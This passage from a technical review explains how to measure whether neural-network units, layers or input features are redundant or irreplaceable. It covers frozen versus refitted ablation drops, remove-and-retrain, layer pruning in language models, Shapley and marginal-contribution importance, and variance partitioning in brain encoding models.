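Dalvi and colleagues chose the best units for each task, but a random choice can also work. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on random subsets of the last hidden layer of image classifiers. In ResNet50, a probe on a random 20% of that layer's units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on the ten-class dataset CIFAR10.

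For three networks pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, the table gives the share of units that could be discarded at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Units in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
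| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The same ResNet50 layer could lose nine-tenths of its units on one task but only a fifth on another, so a layer's redundancy depends on the task.

A random subset of units can be enough even if no unit is a copy of another. Suppose four units carry s1, s2, s1 + s2 and s1 − s2. Any two of them determine both signals, so removing the other two gives a refitted drop of zero for every linear target. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found that in real layers, once k was large enough, a random set of k units performed about as well as the k combinations of units with the most variance.

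They also warn that average accuracy can hide uneven losses, because discarding units increased the differences in accuracy between classes. A small average accuracy drop after refitting may therefore include a large drop for a particular class.

More recent results suggest that the share of dispensable units also depends on the network's architecture. Under the same 99.9% rule, Abedsoltan and colleagues kept more than 80% of ReLU units but at most 17% of SwiGLU units.

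Conclusions from classification may not extend to text generation either. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned the rest. The model kept about 90% of its original performance on classification tasks but only 63% on tasks where it had to generate an answer.

### Removing inputs and retraining from scratch

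Full retraining is better suited to inputs, as in a procedure called remove and retrain, or ROAR. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it to test importance estimators, which score each pixel by how much it influences a network's output. (Sara Hooker, who led this work, is not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.)

ROAR has four steps:

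1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their estimated importance.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the modified images.
4. Compare its test accuracy with that of networks trained on images with random pixels replaced.

A good ranking should cause a larger drop than a random one. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each condition on three image datasets, replacing up to 90% of pixels.

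Retraining made a large difference even in the random control, where the researchers replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels in each image. ResNet50 had an accuracy of 76.7% on intact ImageNet photos. On the modified images, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on those images reached 63.5%, so retraining recovered 83% of the drop. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are highly correlated, so the remaining tenth still contains most of the information needed to classify it.

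The three basic estimators tested performed no better than the random ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine 15 estimates from noisy versions of the same image, performed far better. VarGrad takes the variance of the estimates, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the estimates without squaring them, performed worse than a single estimate.

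An estimator can score poorly on ROAR and still describe the original network correctly, because that network may rely on the top-ranked pixels even if a newly trained network can use others. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one that produced the ranking, and that redundant inputs can keep accuracy from dropping. They recommend removing increasing shares of the inputs and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy, which should come when the last copy of the redundant information is removed.

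In their test on artificial data, only 4 of the 16 inputs carried a signal about the class, but all 16 contained the same strong noise in different proportions. The researchers used the worst possible ranking and removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began to remove the informative inputs.

Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that testing without retraining rewards a bad ranking. But the trained model did use the 12 inputs. Least squares gives them nonzero weights because they help subtract the shared noise, like the noise unit q in the earlier example of suppression. The frozen drop reflected this reliance, while retraining showed that the four informative inputs could cancel the noise without the other 12.

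Retraining can also lead the model to use copies of the removed information that the original model didn't use. If the original model is known to ignore some inputs, Hooker and colleagues advise masking them before retraining, so that the new model can't use them. This shifts the test from what the data allow toward what the original model used.

### When the mask reveals the class

The main objection to ROAR is that the shape of the mask can reveal the class. If an estimator marks exactly the pixels that show a bird, replacing them with a uniform colour leaves a bird-shaped patch. A retrained network can learn to recognise the patch, so replacing the pixels does not remove all the information about the class.

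Let Y be the class, M the mask and X the remaining pixels. The retrained network can use both X and M, so with an ideal network the measured drop is too small by I(Y;M|X), the information that the mask adds to the remaining pixels. A random mask adds none, so the comparison can favour the random ranking, and an accurate estimator may look no better than chance. Removing the same inputs from every example avoids the problem, because a mask that never changes cannot carry information.

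*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites several studies of the problems caused by replacing pixels with a fixed value. One of them, Rong et al. (2022), introduced remove and debias (ROAD), which fills in missing pixels from their neighbours to make the mask harder to detect.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry importance maps, so better filling does not solve every problem. Because blurring a map can't add information about the network that produced it, a test that favours blurring must partly measure something else. The tests possibly favour blurry maps because these remove whole patches, including neighbouring pixels that could have replaced the important ones, while sharp maps leave more of these neighbours in place.

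### Removing layers from language models

When researchers remove hidden layers and retrain the whole network, they can no longer tell whether the remaining layers already did the removed layers' work or learned it during retraining. A transformer can still run without one of its layers because the residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past the gap. Pruning methods often delete the layers whose output is most similar to their input, on the assumption that these contribute least.

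Shrestha and colleagues first removed single layers from three language models without retraining. A few layers seemed dispensable, such as some early ones in Qwen2.5-7B and some deeper ones in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, while summarisation remained largely stable.

Removing layers near the middle also substantially lowered Llama's accuracy in a separate test, where it had to give only the first token of the answer to each of 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6. The losses therefore did not come only from having to produce long answers.

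They then removed several layers and retrained all the remaining weights on school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, using answers written by the intact model. Removing the layers reduced Llama's accuracy on new GSM8K questions from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to at most 51.5%. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral-7B recovered only to 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact.

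Much longer training may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a public model made by removing half of Llama's layers and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half its baseline. Minitron's developers chose the layers and training data differently from Shrestha and colleagues, who therefore treat the result as only suggestive.

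These partial recoveries don't show whether the deleted layers were redundant or irreplaceable. The gains may have come from the remaining layers learning to perform the deleted layers' function, and better training might close the gaps that remain. Shrestha and colleagues limited most of their experiments to a single graphics processor, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

A pruned Llama kept 91.4% of its classification performance after fine-tuning on answers written by the intact model, but about 65.5% after fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers to the same questions. The removed layers were the same in both cases, so the 26-point difference comes from the choice of retraining data.

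### Relearning removed concepts

Pruning can also change what the remaining neurons represent. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) examines this in models fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations. The researchers pruned neurons that were important for particular concepts, retrained each model until it regained its original performance, and compared the concepts the neurons represented before and after.

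The retrained models had redistributed the lost concepts among their neurons, and individual neurons came to represent a mix of old and new concepts. Some neurons had therefore changed their function, which would not have been necessary if exact copies had already existed. Measuring the return to original performance would not have distinguished these two cases.

The remaining neurons may still have encoded part of the removed concepts before retraining. Fitting a new probe right after the pruning, with all other weights frozen, would measure how much they encoded. Any further recovery during retraining could come from relearning, or from later layers making better use of what the neurons already encoded. Retraining only those later layers would help distinguish these two explanations.

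## How should components be grouped, and who gets credit for what they share?

We should group units that carry the same signal when we want to know whether the network can do without that signal, and separate them when we want to know whether it can do without a particular unit. In the four-unit example, a and b both carry s1 and only c carries s2. The refitted drops depend on how we group these three units.

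| Groups | Refitted drop of each group |
|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 0%, 0%, 50% |
| {a, b}, {c} | 50%, 50% |
| {a, c}, {b} | 50%, 0% |

When the copies are in different groups, neither adds to the drop from removing its group. In the last row, for example, the 50% drop from removing {a, c} comes entirely from c. When the copies are in the same group, that group looks as irreplaceable as c.

### Ways to choose the groups

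Most studies group components by architecture, removing whole heads, layers or blocks, because these are easy to switch off. But training can spread a signal over several of them. The language model in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* has a block of logic-like units in each of its 12 layers. Ablating the first layer's block alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats, while ablating any one of the deeper blocks raised it only slightly. The twelve separate increases add up to about 3.5 nats, but ablating all the blocks together raised the loss by 5.16. Much of that increase isn't specific to these blocks, since ablating the same number of random ordinary units in every layer raised the loss by 4.63.

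Grouping units by correlation, as Dalvi and colleagues did for BERT and XLNet, is meant to put copies together. It can fail because two highly correlated units still differ slightly, and the target may depend on that difference. For example, if y = x1 − x2 and the two units have a correlation of 0.9, they look like near-copies, but each has a refitted drop of 95% because predicting y well requires both.

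Researchers can also group components by function, for example by putting the name-mover heads and their backups together. This requires earlier experiments to establish what each component does, and if a component is mislabeled, the drop is measured for the wrong group. Removing a direction instead takes one signal out of many units at once and leaves their other signals in place.

### Removing units in pairs

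*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) looked for redundancy by ablating pairs of units. The network classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. Ablating one of these units lowered accuracy by as much as 44.5 percentage points, though ablating some of them lowered it by only a point or two.

Meyes and colleagues treated a pair of units as redundant if ablating both did more damage than the two single ablations combined. For one pair, ablating both units made the network misclassify more than half of the images of the digit 6, although ablating either unit alone did not affect those images. They concluded that either unit alone represented the necessary features well enough.

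Accuracy can hold steady when either of two units is ablated and fall when both are, even if the units aren't redundant, because accuracy falls only when a wrong digit overtakes the right one. Suppose the right digit leads by 1.5 points, and two units with unrelated evidence contribute 1 point each. Ablating either unit leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer stays correct. Ablating both puts the right digit 0.5 behind, so the answer becomes wrong, although neither unit could replace the other.

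One result fits this explanation better than it fits redundancy. Ablating two other units separately improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 and 0.45 points, and ablating both improved it by 5.16, more than the sum. Copies of a useful feature wouldn't explain that. Refitting the readout after each single removal would be a better test, since a true copy could then compensate for the removed unit.

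In a second experiment, Meyes and colleagues grouped the filters of VGG-19, a much larger image classifier, by the similarity of their weights. Ablating a quarter of the filters in a layer did far more damage in some layers than in others, and almost none in one layer. They suggest that other filters carried the same features, but the result would be the same if the ablated filters were irrelevant.

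They also removed random filters from the two most important layers and retrained the network. Even with about 80% of a layer's filters gone, accuracy on the five highest-scoring classes recovered to within 4 points of the original. They froze only the layers before the damaged one, so its remaining filters could have learned the missing features during retraining.

### Ablating a unit or a direction

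A signal can be important even if every unit that carries it is individually dispensable. With ten evenly weighted copies of the target, ablating one reduces the explained variance by only 1%, but removing the direction in which all ten vary together reduces it by 100%.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* reports a similar contrast in a trained model. Ablating one unit that distinguishes function words from content words had almost no effect, but removing the corresponding direction from the first layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. The ratio was 228 for a direction that marks sentence boundaries. The paper concludes that ablating units in a redundant network systematically understates how important their features are.

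These ratios don't measure the absolute damage, and a random direction may be too weak a control. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so a random direction contains about 1/768 of the variance on average. If the loss grew in proportion to the variance removed, a direction with 19% of the variance would reach a ratio of 148 regardless of what it represented. Jiang avoided this problem by using random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's direction. Ablating a direction is still a frozen drop, so it doesn't rule out an unused copy along another direction.

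### When removing one unit at a time fails

Testing every possible group is rarely feasible. A *greedy* search instead removes the unit with the smallest drop, recomputes the drops of the remaining units, and repeats. Recomputing the drops keeps the search from deleting both copies of a duplicated unit.

*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) applied greedy removal to a digit classifier with 20 hidden units, scoring each set of units by how much information about the digit it passed to the output. The greedy search needed 210 evaluations and took about 30 seconds, while testing all 1,048,575 sets took about 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets contained more information than the greedy choice. That could still be many sets, since there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 units.

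They describe how redundancy can make the search keep more units than necessary. Suppose two units together carry all the information, and three others together carry it too. With all five present, removing any one loses no information, so the search can't tell which to remove. If it happens to remove one of the pair, it ends up with the other three, although two would have been enough. Following every tied option would solve this but take much more computation.

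Greedy removal can also fail without a tie. Let y = s1 + s2, where one unit carries s1, another carries s2, and a third carries s1 + s2 plus noise with variance 0.1. The first two units together predict y perfectly, so removing the noisy unit doesn't reduce the explained variance, while removing either of the others reduces it by 4.5%. The search therefore removes the noisy unit first. When it then reduces the set to one unit, it is left with s1 or s2, which predicts only 50% of the variance, although the noisy unit alone would have predicted 95%.

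Hintze and Adami give a proof that greedy removal is safe without redundancy. For three units, they prove that if removing unit 3 alone loses the least information, removing units 1 and 2 together loses at least as much. But with an ideal readout, this is true even with redundancy, because removing more units never loses less information. The proof doesn't guarantee that the search finds the best set of each size.

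They expected redundant sets to be uncommon. But in their ordinarily trained network, many units passed on information without being individually essential, which they attribute to redundancy.

### Shared variance among three or more groups

With more than two groups, some of the variance may be common to one pair and some to all the groups. *Commonality analysis* gives each combination of groups its own term, so k groups have 2^k − 1 terms. Computing them requires a readout for every combination, which means 7 readouts for three groups and 1,023 for ten.

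Let R(AB) be the score of a readout fitted on groups A and B, and similarly for the other combinations. For groups A, B and C, the formulas are:

unique to A = R(ABC) − R(BC)

common to A and B only = R(AC) + R(BC) − R(C) − R(ABC)

common to all three = R(A) + R(B) + R(C) − R(AB) − R(AC) − R(BC) + R(ABC)

The remaining terms follow by swapping the letters. For example, suppose the target is the sum of five independent signals, s1 to s5, each contributing a fifth of the target's variance. Group A has separate units for s1, s2 and s3; group B for s2, s3 and s4; and group C for s3 and s5.

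Groups A and B each score 60% alone, and C scores 40%. Every pair lacks one signal and so scores 80%, and all three together score 100%. The formulas give 20% unique to each group, 80 + 80 − 40 − 100 = 20% common to A and B only, and 60 + 60 + 40 − 240 + 100 = 20% common to all three. The terms for A and C only and for B and C only are zero. These values are correct because only A and B share s2, and all three share s3.

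Suppression makes the terms harder to interpret. Let B carry y + n, where y is the target and n is noise of equal variance, and let A and C both carry only n. A readout can use either A or C to subtract the noise from B. Commonality analysis assigns 100% to B, +50% to the overlap of A and C, and −50% to the overlap of all three. The +50% term correctly reflects that A and C are interchangeable, but neither predicts any of the target on its own.

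### Three ways to assign the credit

Researchers often want a single number per unit, so they need a rule for crediting what units share. The refitted drop credits it to no unit, and the alone score credits all of it to every unit that has it. *Shapley values*, from game theory, divide it among the units. A unit's Shapley value is the average gain in performance from adding it to the readout, taken over every order in which the units could be added one at a time.

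In our example, the copy a adds 50% if it enters before b and nothing if it enters after b. It enters before b in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 25%. The independent unit c always adds 50%.

| Rule | a (copy of s1) | b (copy of s1) | c (s2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted drop | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Alone score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |
| Shapley value | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

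Shapley values divide every commonality term equally among the groups that share it. In the five-signal example, A gets its unique 20%, half of the 20% it shares with B, and a third of the 20% common to all three groups, for a total of 36.7%. B also gets 36.7%, and C gets 26.7%.

The total is correct, but each unit's share depends on how many copies are in the layer. Adding a third copy of s1 would lower each copy's value from 25% to 16.7%, even though the first two had not changed. Someone who kept only the units with high values might discard all three copies and lose s1.

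*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects more generally to requiring that credits add up to a total. Additivity is natural for a linear model with independent inputs, but in other models users may mistake a score for the effect of changing one input alone. The paper accepts that such requirements can be appropriate.

### Refitted models or one frozen model

The values in the table come from refitting the readout for every combination of units. Researchers more often calculate Shapley values for one trained model, which can give different results. Suppose the readout has weights w on a, 1 − w on b and 1 on c, and we replace absent units with their means. The squared error falls by 50%·(2w − w²) if we add a before b, and by 50%·w² if we add it after b. The Shapley value of a is the average of the two, 50%·w.

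With equal weights, each copy therefore gets 25%, the same as with refitting. With weights (1, 0, 1), copy a gets 50% and copy b gets nothing. With (2, −1, 1), which is also a perfect readout, copy a gets 100% and copy b gets −50%. Shapley values calculated with mean ablation describe the readout being ablated, as frozen drops do.

A frozen model can also give results that don't depend on w. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) defines contributions to a single prediction by averaging the model's output over the absent inputs, given the values of the present ones. Either copy's value determines the other's, so a and b get equal credit for any w. For a linear readout with jointly normal units, using these averages as predictions gives the same score as refitting. Anyone reporting a Shapley value should therefore state how the method replaces absent units, because a value "computed on the trained model" may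 or may not depend on w.

Changing the groups after training takes little computation when the model is frozen. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) studied models that add up a separate function of each input, and scored each group of inputs by the average absolute value of its combined contribution. Their training method splits the signal evenly between exact copies of an input, so two copies together scored about twice as much as either one.

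In another simulation by Bosschieter and colleagues, two strongly correlated inputs had opposite effects, and the pair scored lower than either input alone because their contributions nearly cancelled. They also note that other training methods deliberately give all the signal to one of the correlated inputs, so the individual scores also depend on the training method.

### Credit for the largest gain

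*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav and colleagues, 2020) proposes *marginal contribution importance* (MCI), a rule under which copying an input does not reduce its credit. MCI credits each input with the largest gain it produces when added to any set of other inputs, with a refit each time. Hi-Fi uses the same largest gain to measure synergy. In the example with two copies, all three units get 50%, because a adds 50% to any set without b.

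The rule is meant to explain relationships in data, where an input shouldn't lose importance because someone recorded it twice. It also detects inputs that are useful only in combination. But the number of refits doubles with each added input, and taking the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate small effects.

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) proposed a faster alternative. To score an input x, the method transforms all the other inputs to remove everything that depends on x, then measures how much performance improves when x is added to them. If the transformation loses no other information, x gets full credit for whatever it shares with the other inputs.

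For a linear readout scored by variance, the new method's score equals the alone score. The transformed inputs are uncorrelated with x, so adding x increases the explained variance by its squared correlation with the target. The method can therefore add something to the alone score only when there are nonlinear effects. In one simulation, two correlated inputs had an extra effect that depended on whether their signs matched. The new method gave them more credit than it gave two inputs without this effect, while MCI gave all four roughly the same.

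Janssen and colleagues also compared the methods on the activity of 50 genes in 571 patients, each with one of four types of breast cancer. Ten of the genes had known links to breast cancer, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 between patients to remove any real relationship. Every method detected all ten linked genes. The "variation" column gives the average interquartile range of the scores over repeated runs, relative to their median.

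| Method | Shuffled genes correctly given zero | Variation | Inputs processed in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, with a shortcut | 0% | 6.6% | 130 |
| Ultra-marginal, linear regression | 97.5% | 41.9% | 4,010 |
| Ultra-marginal, optimal transport | 77.5% | 28.5% | 3,000 |

The new method was better at identifying irrelevant genes, but its scores were less stable. It also requires removing all dependence on x, which neither of the two transformations did on a hydrology dataset with more overlap between inputs.

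The two rules disagree about noise that helps a readout. In the earlier example, where one unit carries y + n and another only n, MCI gives the noise unit 50% of the credit, while its ultra-marginal score is zero. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022), a preprint, argues that zero is right because the noise has no causal connection to the target. That makes sense for learning about the data, but a researcher who wants to know which units the network can do without should count the noise unit, because no other unit can replace it.

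Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) show in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that some essential properties of importance scores are incompatible, so the disagreement can't be resolved by finding a rule that has them all.

### Encoding models of the brain

Neuroscientists routinely use refitting to divide credit between groups of features. In a typical experiment, a person listens to stories while a scanner records blood-oxygen signals in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called *voxels*. An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts each voxel's signal from features of the story, such as a language model's activations for its words. The *brain score* is the correlation between predicted and recorded signals on held-out data.

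A language model's activations may predict a voxel because they represent meaning or because they reflect how fast the speaker is talking, and a high brain score doesn't distinguish the two. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) therefore fits one model on sound and word rate, and another that adds features derived from a language model. The difference in explained variance is what the added features contribute beyond sound and word rate. The paper credits de Heer and colleagues with establishing this method, called *variance partitioning*.

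*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) applies the two-group version to activations from LLaMA2-7B and a set of interpretable semantic features. It fits three models for each voxel, one on each group and one on both, and squares their brain scores before subtracting. Squaring turns a chance correlation of −0.1 into 1% explained variance, so a voxel that neither group predicts can appear to be partly explained. The study's permutation test, which breaks the link between predictions and recordings 1,000 times, helps separate such chance values from real effects.

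Some studies report the results on a different scale. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* takes the square root of each share of variance so that readers can compare it with the correlations. These square roots don't add up to the square root of the total. For example, shares of 1% and 3% add up to 4%, but their square roots, 0.10 and 0.17, add up to 0.27, while the square root of 4% is 0.20.

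### One penalty per group

Encoding models often have more features than they can reliably fit, so researchers use *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights. With a single penalty, a small group of useful features and a large group of noisy ones must share a setting. *Banded ridge regression* gives each group its own. For two groups with features X1 and X2 and weights b1 and b2, it minimises

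|y − X1b1 − X2b2|² + λ1|b1|² + λ2|b2|²

and chooses the penalties λ1 and λ2 by cross-validation, meaning by performance on data left out of the fit.

Using one ridge penalty for all feature groups can distort the variance partition. Suppose all the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the model is fitted on n examples. Ridge then multiplies each least-squares weight by n/(n + λ). If suppressing the noisy group requires λ = n, that penalty also halves every useful weight, and the model loses a quarter of the variance that the useful group could explain. The joint model may then score lower than a model fitted on the useful group alone, which makes the noisy group's unique variance negative. With separate penalties, the noisy group's λ2 can be very large while the useful group's λ1 stays small.

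*The cortical representation of language timescales is shared between reading and listening* used this method to fit ten groups together, eight for different timescales of language and two for basic properties of sounds and images. One stated reason for using separate penalties was to avoid such biases.

Separate penalties also let banded ridge regression effectively drop groups that are redundant or don't predict the response. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) describe this in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* and propose a way to divide the joint model's explained variance between groups. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial, divides explained variance this way between semantic and visual motion features.

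This division requires only one joint model, but it describes that model's fitted weights. If two groups carry the same information, fitting may suppress either one, and the other then gets all the credit for what they share. Refitting without each group in turn would show that either can replace the other.

### What language models share with the brain

Untrained transformers can predict brain responses, and some researchers had taken this as evidence that the architecture itself processes language as the brain does. Feghhi, Hadidi and Song used variance partitioning to weaken this argument in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). They also found that sentence length, position and simple word vectors could explain most of the brain score of trained models on the dataset they studied. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little.

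*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and Song, 2026) reported similar problems across several datasets. Position and word rate fully accounted for the predictions of untrained models and were competitive with trained ones. Some earlier studies had also shuffled the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Brain signals change slowly, so a shuffled test set contains moments almost identical to ones in the training set. Hadidi and colleagues tested only regions that respond to language, and warned that these simple features may have a particular advantage there.

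*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for GPT-2 XL. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researchers sorted the layer 24 features into categories such as semantic, syntactic and lexical (concerning individual words). Together, the features explained 9.2% of the variance in brain responses.

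| Measurement | Share of the 9.2% |
|---|---|
| Semantic features alone | 88% |
| Unique to semantic features | 52% |
| Unique to lexical features | 0% |
| Unique to all other categories | 20% |
| Not unique to any category | 28% |

The semantic features alone explain 88% of what the full language model explains about the brain, but the model refitted without them still explains 48%, so the high alone score doesn't show that the model predicts the brain almost entirely through meaning. Part of the 88% also seems to come from using a large group. Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones reached a correlation of 0.213, compared with 0.285 for the semantic features. Squaring these correlations suggests that the random features explained about half as much as the full model.

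The study suggests that the 28% reflects interactions between meaning and syntax. But the 28% is the total of all the common terms, and the semantic features' overlap with the other categories is 88 − 52 = 36%, so the common terms among the remaining categories must add up to −8%. This negative value could come from suppression, estimation error, or slightly different ways of calculating the two percentages.

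Other results suggest that language models do contribute something beyond simpler features. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared concept representations from language models with three simpler kinds, including standard word vectors. It first reduced the language-model representations to the same number of dimensions as each alternative, so that size alone couldn't give them an advantage. The language-model representations still explained more variance across the brain's visual system.

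Such a contribution doesn't have to come from a shared way of processing language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted brain activity during stories in Mandarin, English and French. If the match came from predicting upcoming words, the layers' brain scores should have followed a measure of how improbable each word is under the model, but they didn't. One possible explanation in the paper is that brain scores mostly reflect stable word meanings shared by people and language models.

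## Which measurements support a claim that a component is unique or redundant?

A claim that no other component can replace a group requires a large refitted drop. If the claim is that the group is redundant, it requires both a refitted drop near zero and a high alone score, because an irrelevant group also has a refitted drop near zero. The frozen drop is not enough to establish either claim.

| Frozen drop | Refitted drop | Alone score | Reading | Check that could overturn it |
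|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Used and not replaceable | Refit with a more flexible readout, which may recover the loss |
| High | Near 0 | High | Used but replaceable | Ablate with a different replacement value, which may shrink the frozen drop |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | High | Present but not relied on | Ablate the group together with its suspected substitutes, which may reveal a backup |
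| Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | No information that this kind of readout can extract | Try a nonlinear readout, and repeat the test after removing other groups |
| Any | High | Near 0 | Synergy or suppression | Remove the suspected partner first, after which the refitted drop should vanish |
| Below the refitted drop | Above the frozen drop | Any | Estimation fault or changed loss | Score both drops on the fitting data, with the same loss and the same full readout |

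The top four rows match units c, a, b and d in the four-unit example. Many real groups fall between the rows. In the two-unit example with a correlation of 0.9, x1 had a frozen drop of 26%, a refitted drop of 5% and an alone score of 95%, so it is mostly, but not completely, replaceable. The alone score minus the refitted drop equals redundancy minus synergy, so a positive difference is a lower limit on the redundant information.

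A group's alone score, refitted drop and frozen drop can all be near zero even when the group can replace another. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen describe a target that is the product of two independent inputs, Z and W, plus noise. A third input, Q, is correlated with Z. Each input has an alone score of zero, even with an ideal readout. If the correlation is 0.9 and the product has variance 1, the refitted drops are 0.19 for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. In a network that uses Z and W directly, the frozen drop for Q is also zero. Yet Q can replace 81% of what Z contributes, which becomes visible only after Z is removed.

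The pattern in the last row of the table can also arise because the network's own readout is not the best one for the target. If the readout in the four-unit example ignored c, the frozen drop of c would be zero, but its refitted drop would still be 50%, because a readout refitted on all four units would use c. Refitting the full readout before calculating the frozen drop removes this discrepancy.

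### Overfitting, penalties and random seeds

Suppose the target is the sum of one unit and some noise, each with variance 1. A layer contains this unit and 49 irrelevant ones, all independent and normally distributed. A readout fitted to 101 examples has an average error on new examples of 1 + 50/(101 − 50 − 1) = 2, which is no better than guessing the mean.

Removing 40 of the irrelevant units and refitting lowers the average error to 1 + 10/(101 − 10 − 1) = 1.11. The refitted drop is therefore −44% of the target's variance, although the true value is zero. Such a negative drop means the readout had too little data to estimate all its weights. It can also hide a real contribution from the removed group.

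A penalty on squared weights can make a large group look more important than a small one that carries the same signal. Suppose the target is a signal with variance 1, group A contains nine exact copies of it, and group B contains one. With n examples and a penalty of n times the sum of squared weights, a readout on k copies predicts k/(k + 1) of the signal, which is 9/10 for A and 1/2 for B. A does better because spreading the weight over more copies reduces the penalty.

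| Copies available | Share of the signal predicted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (both groups) | 10/11 | 0.8% |
| 9 (group A) | 9/10 | 1% |
| 1 (group B) | 1/2 | 25% |

After refitting, the drop is 24% when A is removed and 0.2% when B is removed, even though either group could completely replace the other. Choosing the penalty again for each refit fixes this example, because the best penalty for a single noiseless copy is zero. Banded ridge regression addresses the same problem in joint models.

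Readouts trained by gradient descent also vary with the random seed. If a readout's score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across seeds, the difference between two readouts has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so one run of each readout is not enough to establish a drop of 1 point. Averaging ten runs of each reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.45 points.

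Repeating the refit leaves the original network unchanged, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. Suppose half of all training runs in the four-unit example put the weight on copy a and half put it on copy b. The average frozen drop of copy a is then 25%, but in each network it is either 50% or zero.

### Why permutation flags irrelevant inputs

Shuffling an input in a fixed model can make the input look important when it is only correlated with one that matters. Suppose inputs x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The target is x1 plus noise, so the true weight of x2 is zero. Least squares fitted to a limited training set might give weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

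On new data, the prediction then gives x1 too little weight, and x2 partly compensates. Shuffling x2 removes this compensation and raises the squared error by 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.018. Weights of 1.1 and −0.1 give the same increase. When the correlation is positive, least squares tends to overestimate one weight when it underestimates the other, so the apparent importance of x2 is positive on average.

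This is a small example of Chamma and colleagues' result for linear models, described earlier. A larger test set shrinks the standard error but not the 0.018, so it makes the false result more statistically significant.

Conditional permutation avoids the problem by preserving the correlation. Chamma and colleagues predict the input from all the others, usually with a random forest, and shuffle only the part the forest could not predict. In the example, the new x2 is still correlated with x1 and still corrects the same error, so its drop is zero.

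They compared the two methods using neural networks on simulated data with 300 examples and 100 inputs, five of which affected the target. Both methods ranked the inputs almost equally well. But as the correlation between inputs increased, ordinary permutation flagged more than the intended 5% of irrelevant inputs, while conditional permutation stayed at 5%. When they predicted age from UK Biobank volunteers' brain scans and social data, conditional permutation did not flag 16 of the 66 brain inputs that ordinary permutation had flagged. Nobody knows which of these inputs matter, so this result shows only that the choice of method affects which inputs are flagged in practice.

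In the simulation by Burk and colleagues, x2 is correlated with x1 but does not affect the target. Shuffling x2 lowered the share of variance explained by XGBoost by 0.0011 (95% interval 0.0005 to 0.0017), while a conditional test with a random forest found no significant effect (adjusted p = 0.11). The XGBoost models probably did rely on x2 slightly, so the shuffling result is a false positive only if someone reads it as evidence that x2 has information about the target that the other inputs lack.

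### Testing a drop whose true value is zero

Standard tests don't work when the true refitted drop is exactly zero. If a group adds nothing, the ideal readouts with and without it make identical predictions, so their errors are equal on every example. The difference in error then has zero mean and zero variance. The usual test divides the mean by its standard error, which here is zero divided by zero.

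Fitted readouts are never ideal, so they differ for reasons unrelated to the group's information. With a large test set, such a difference can be highly statistically significant. When Burk and colleagues refitted a random forest once without the irrelevant input x4, the drop was only 0.004, but the adjusted p-value was about 2 × 10⁻³³.

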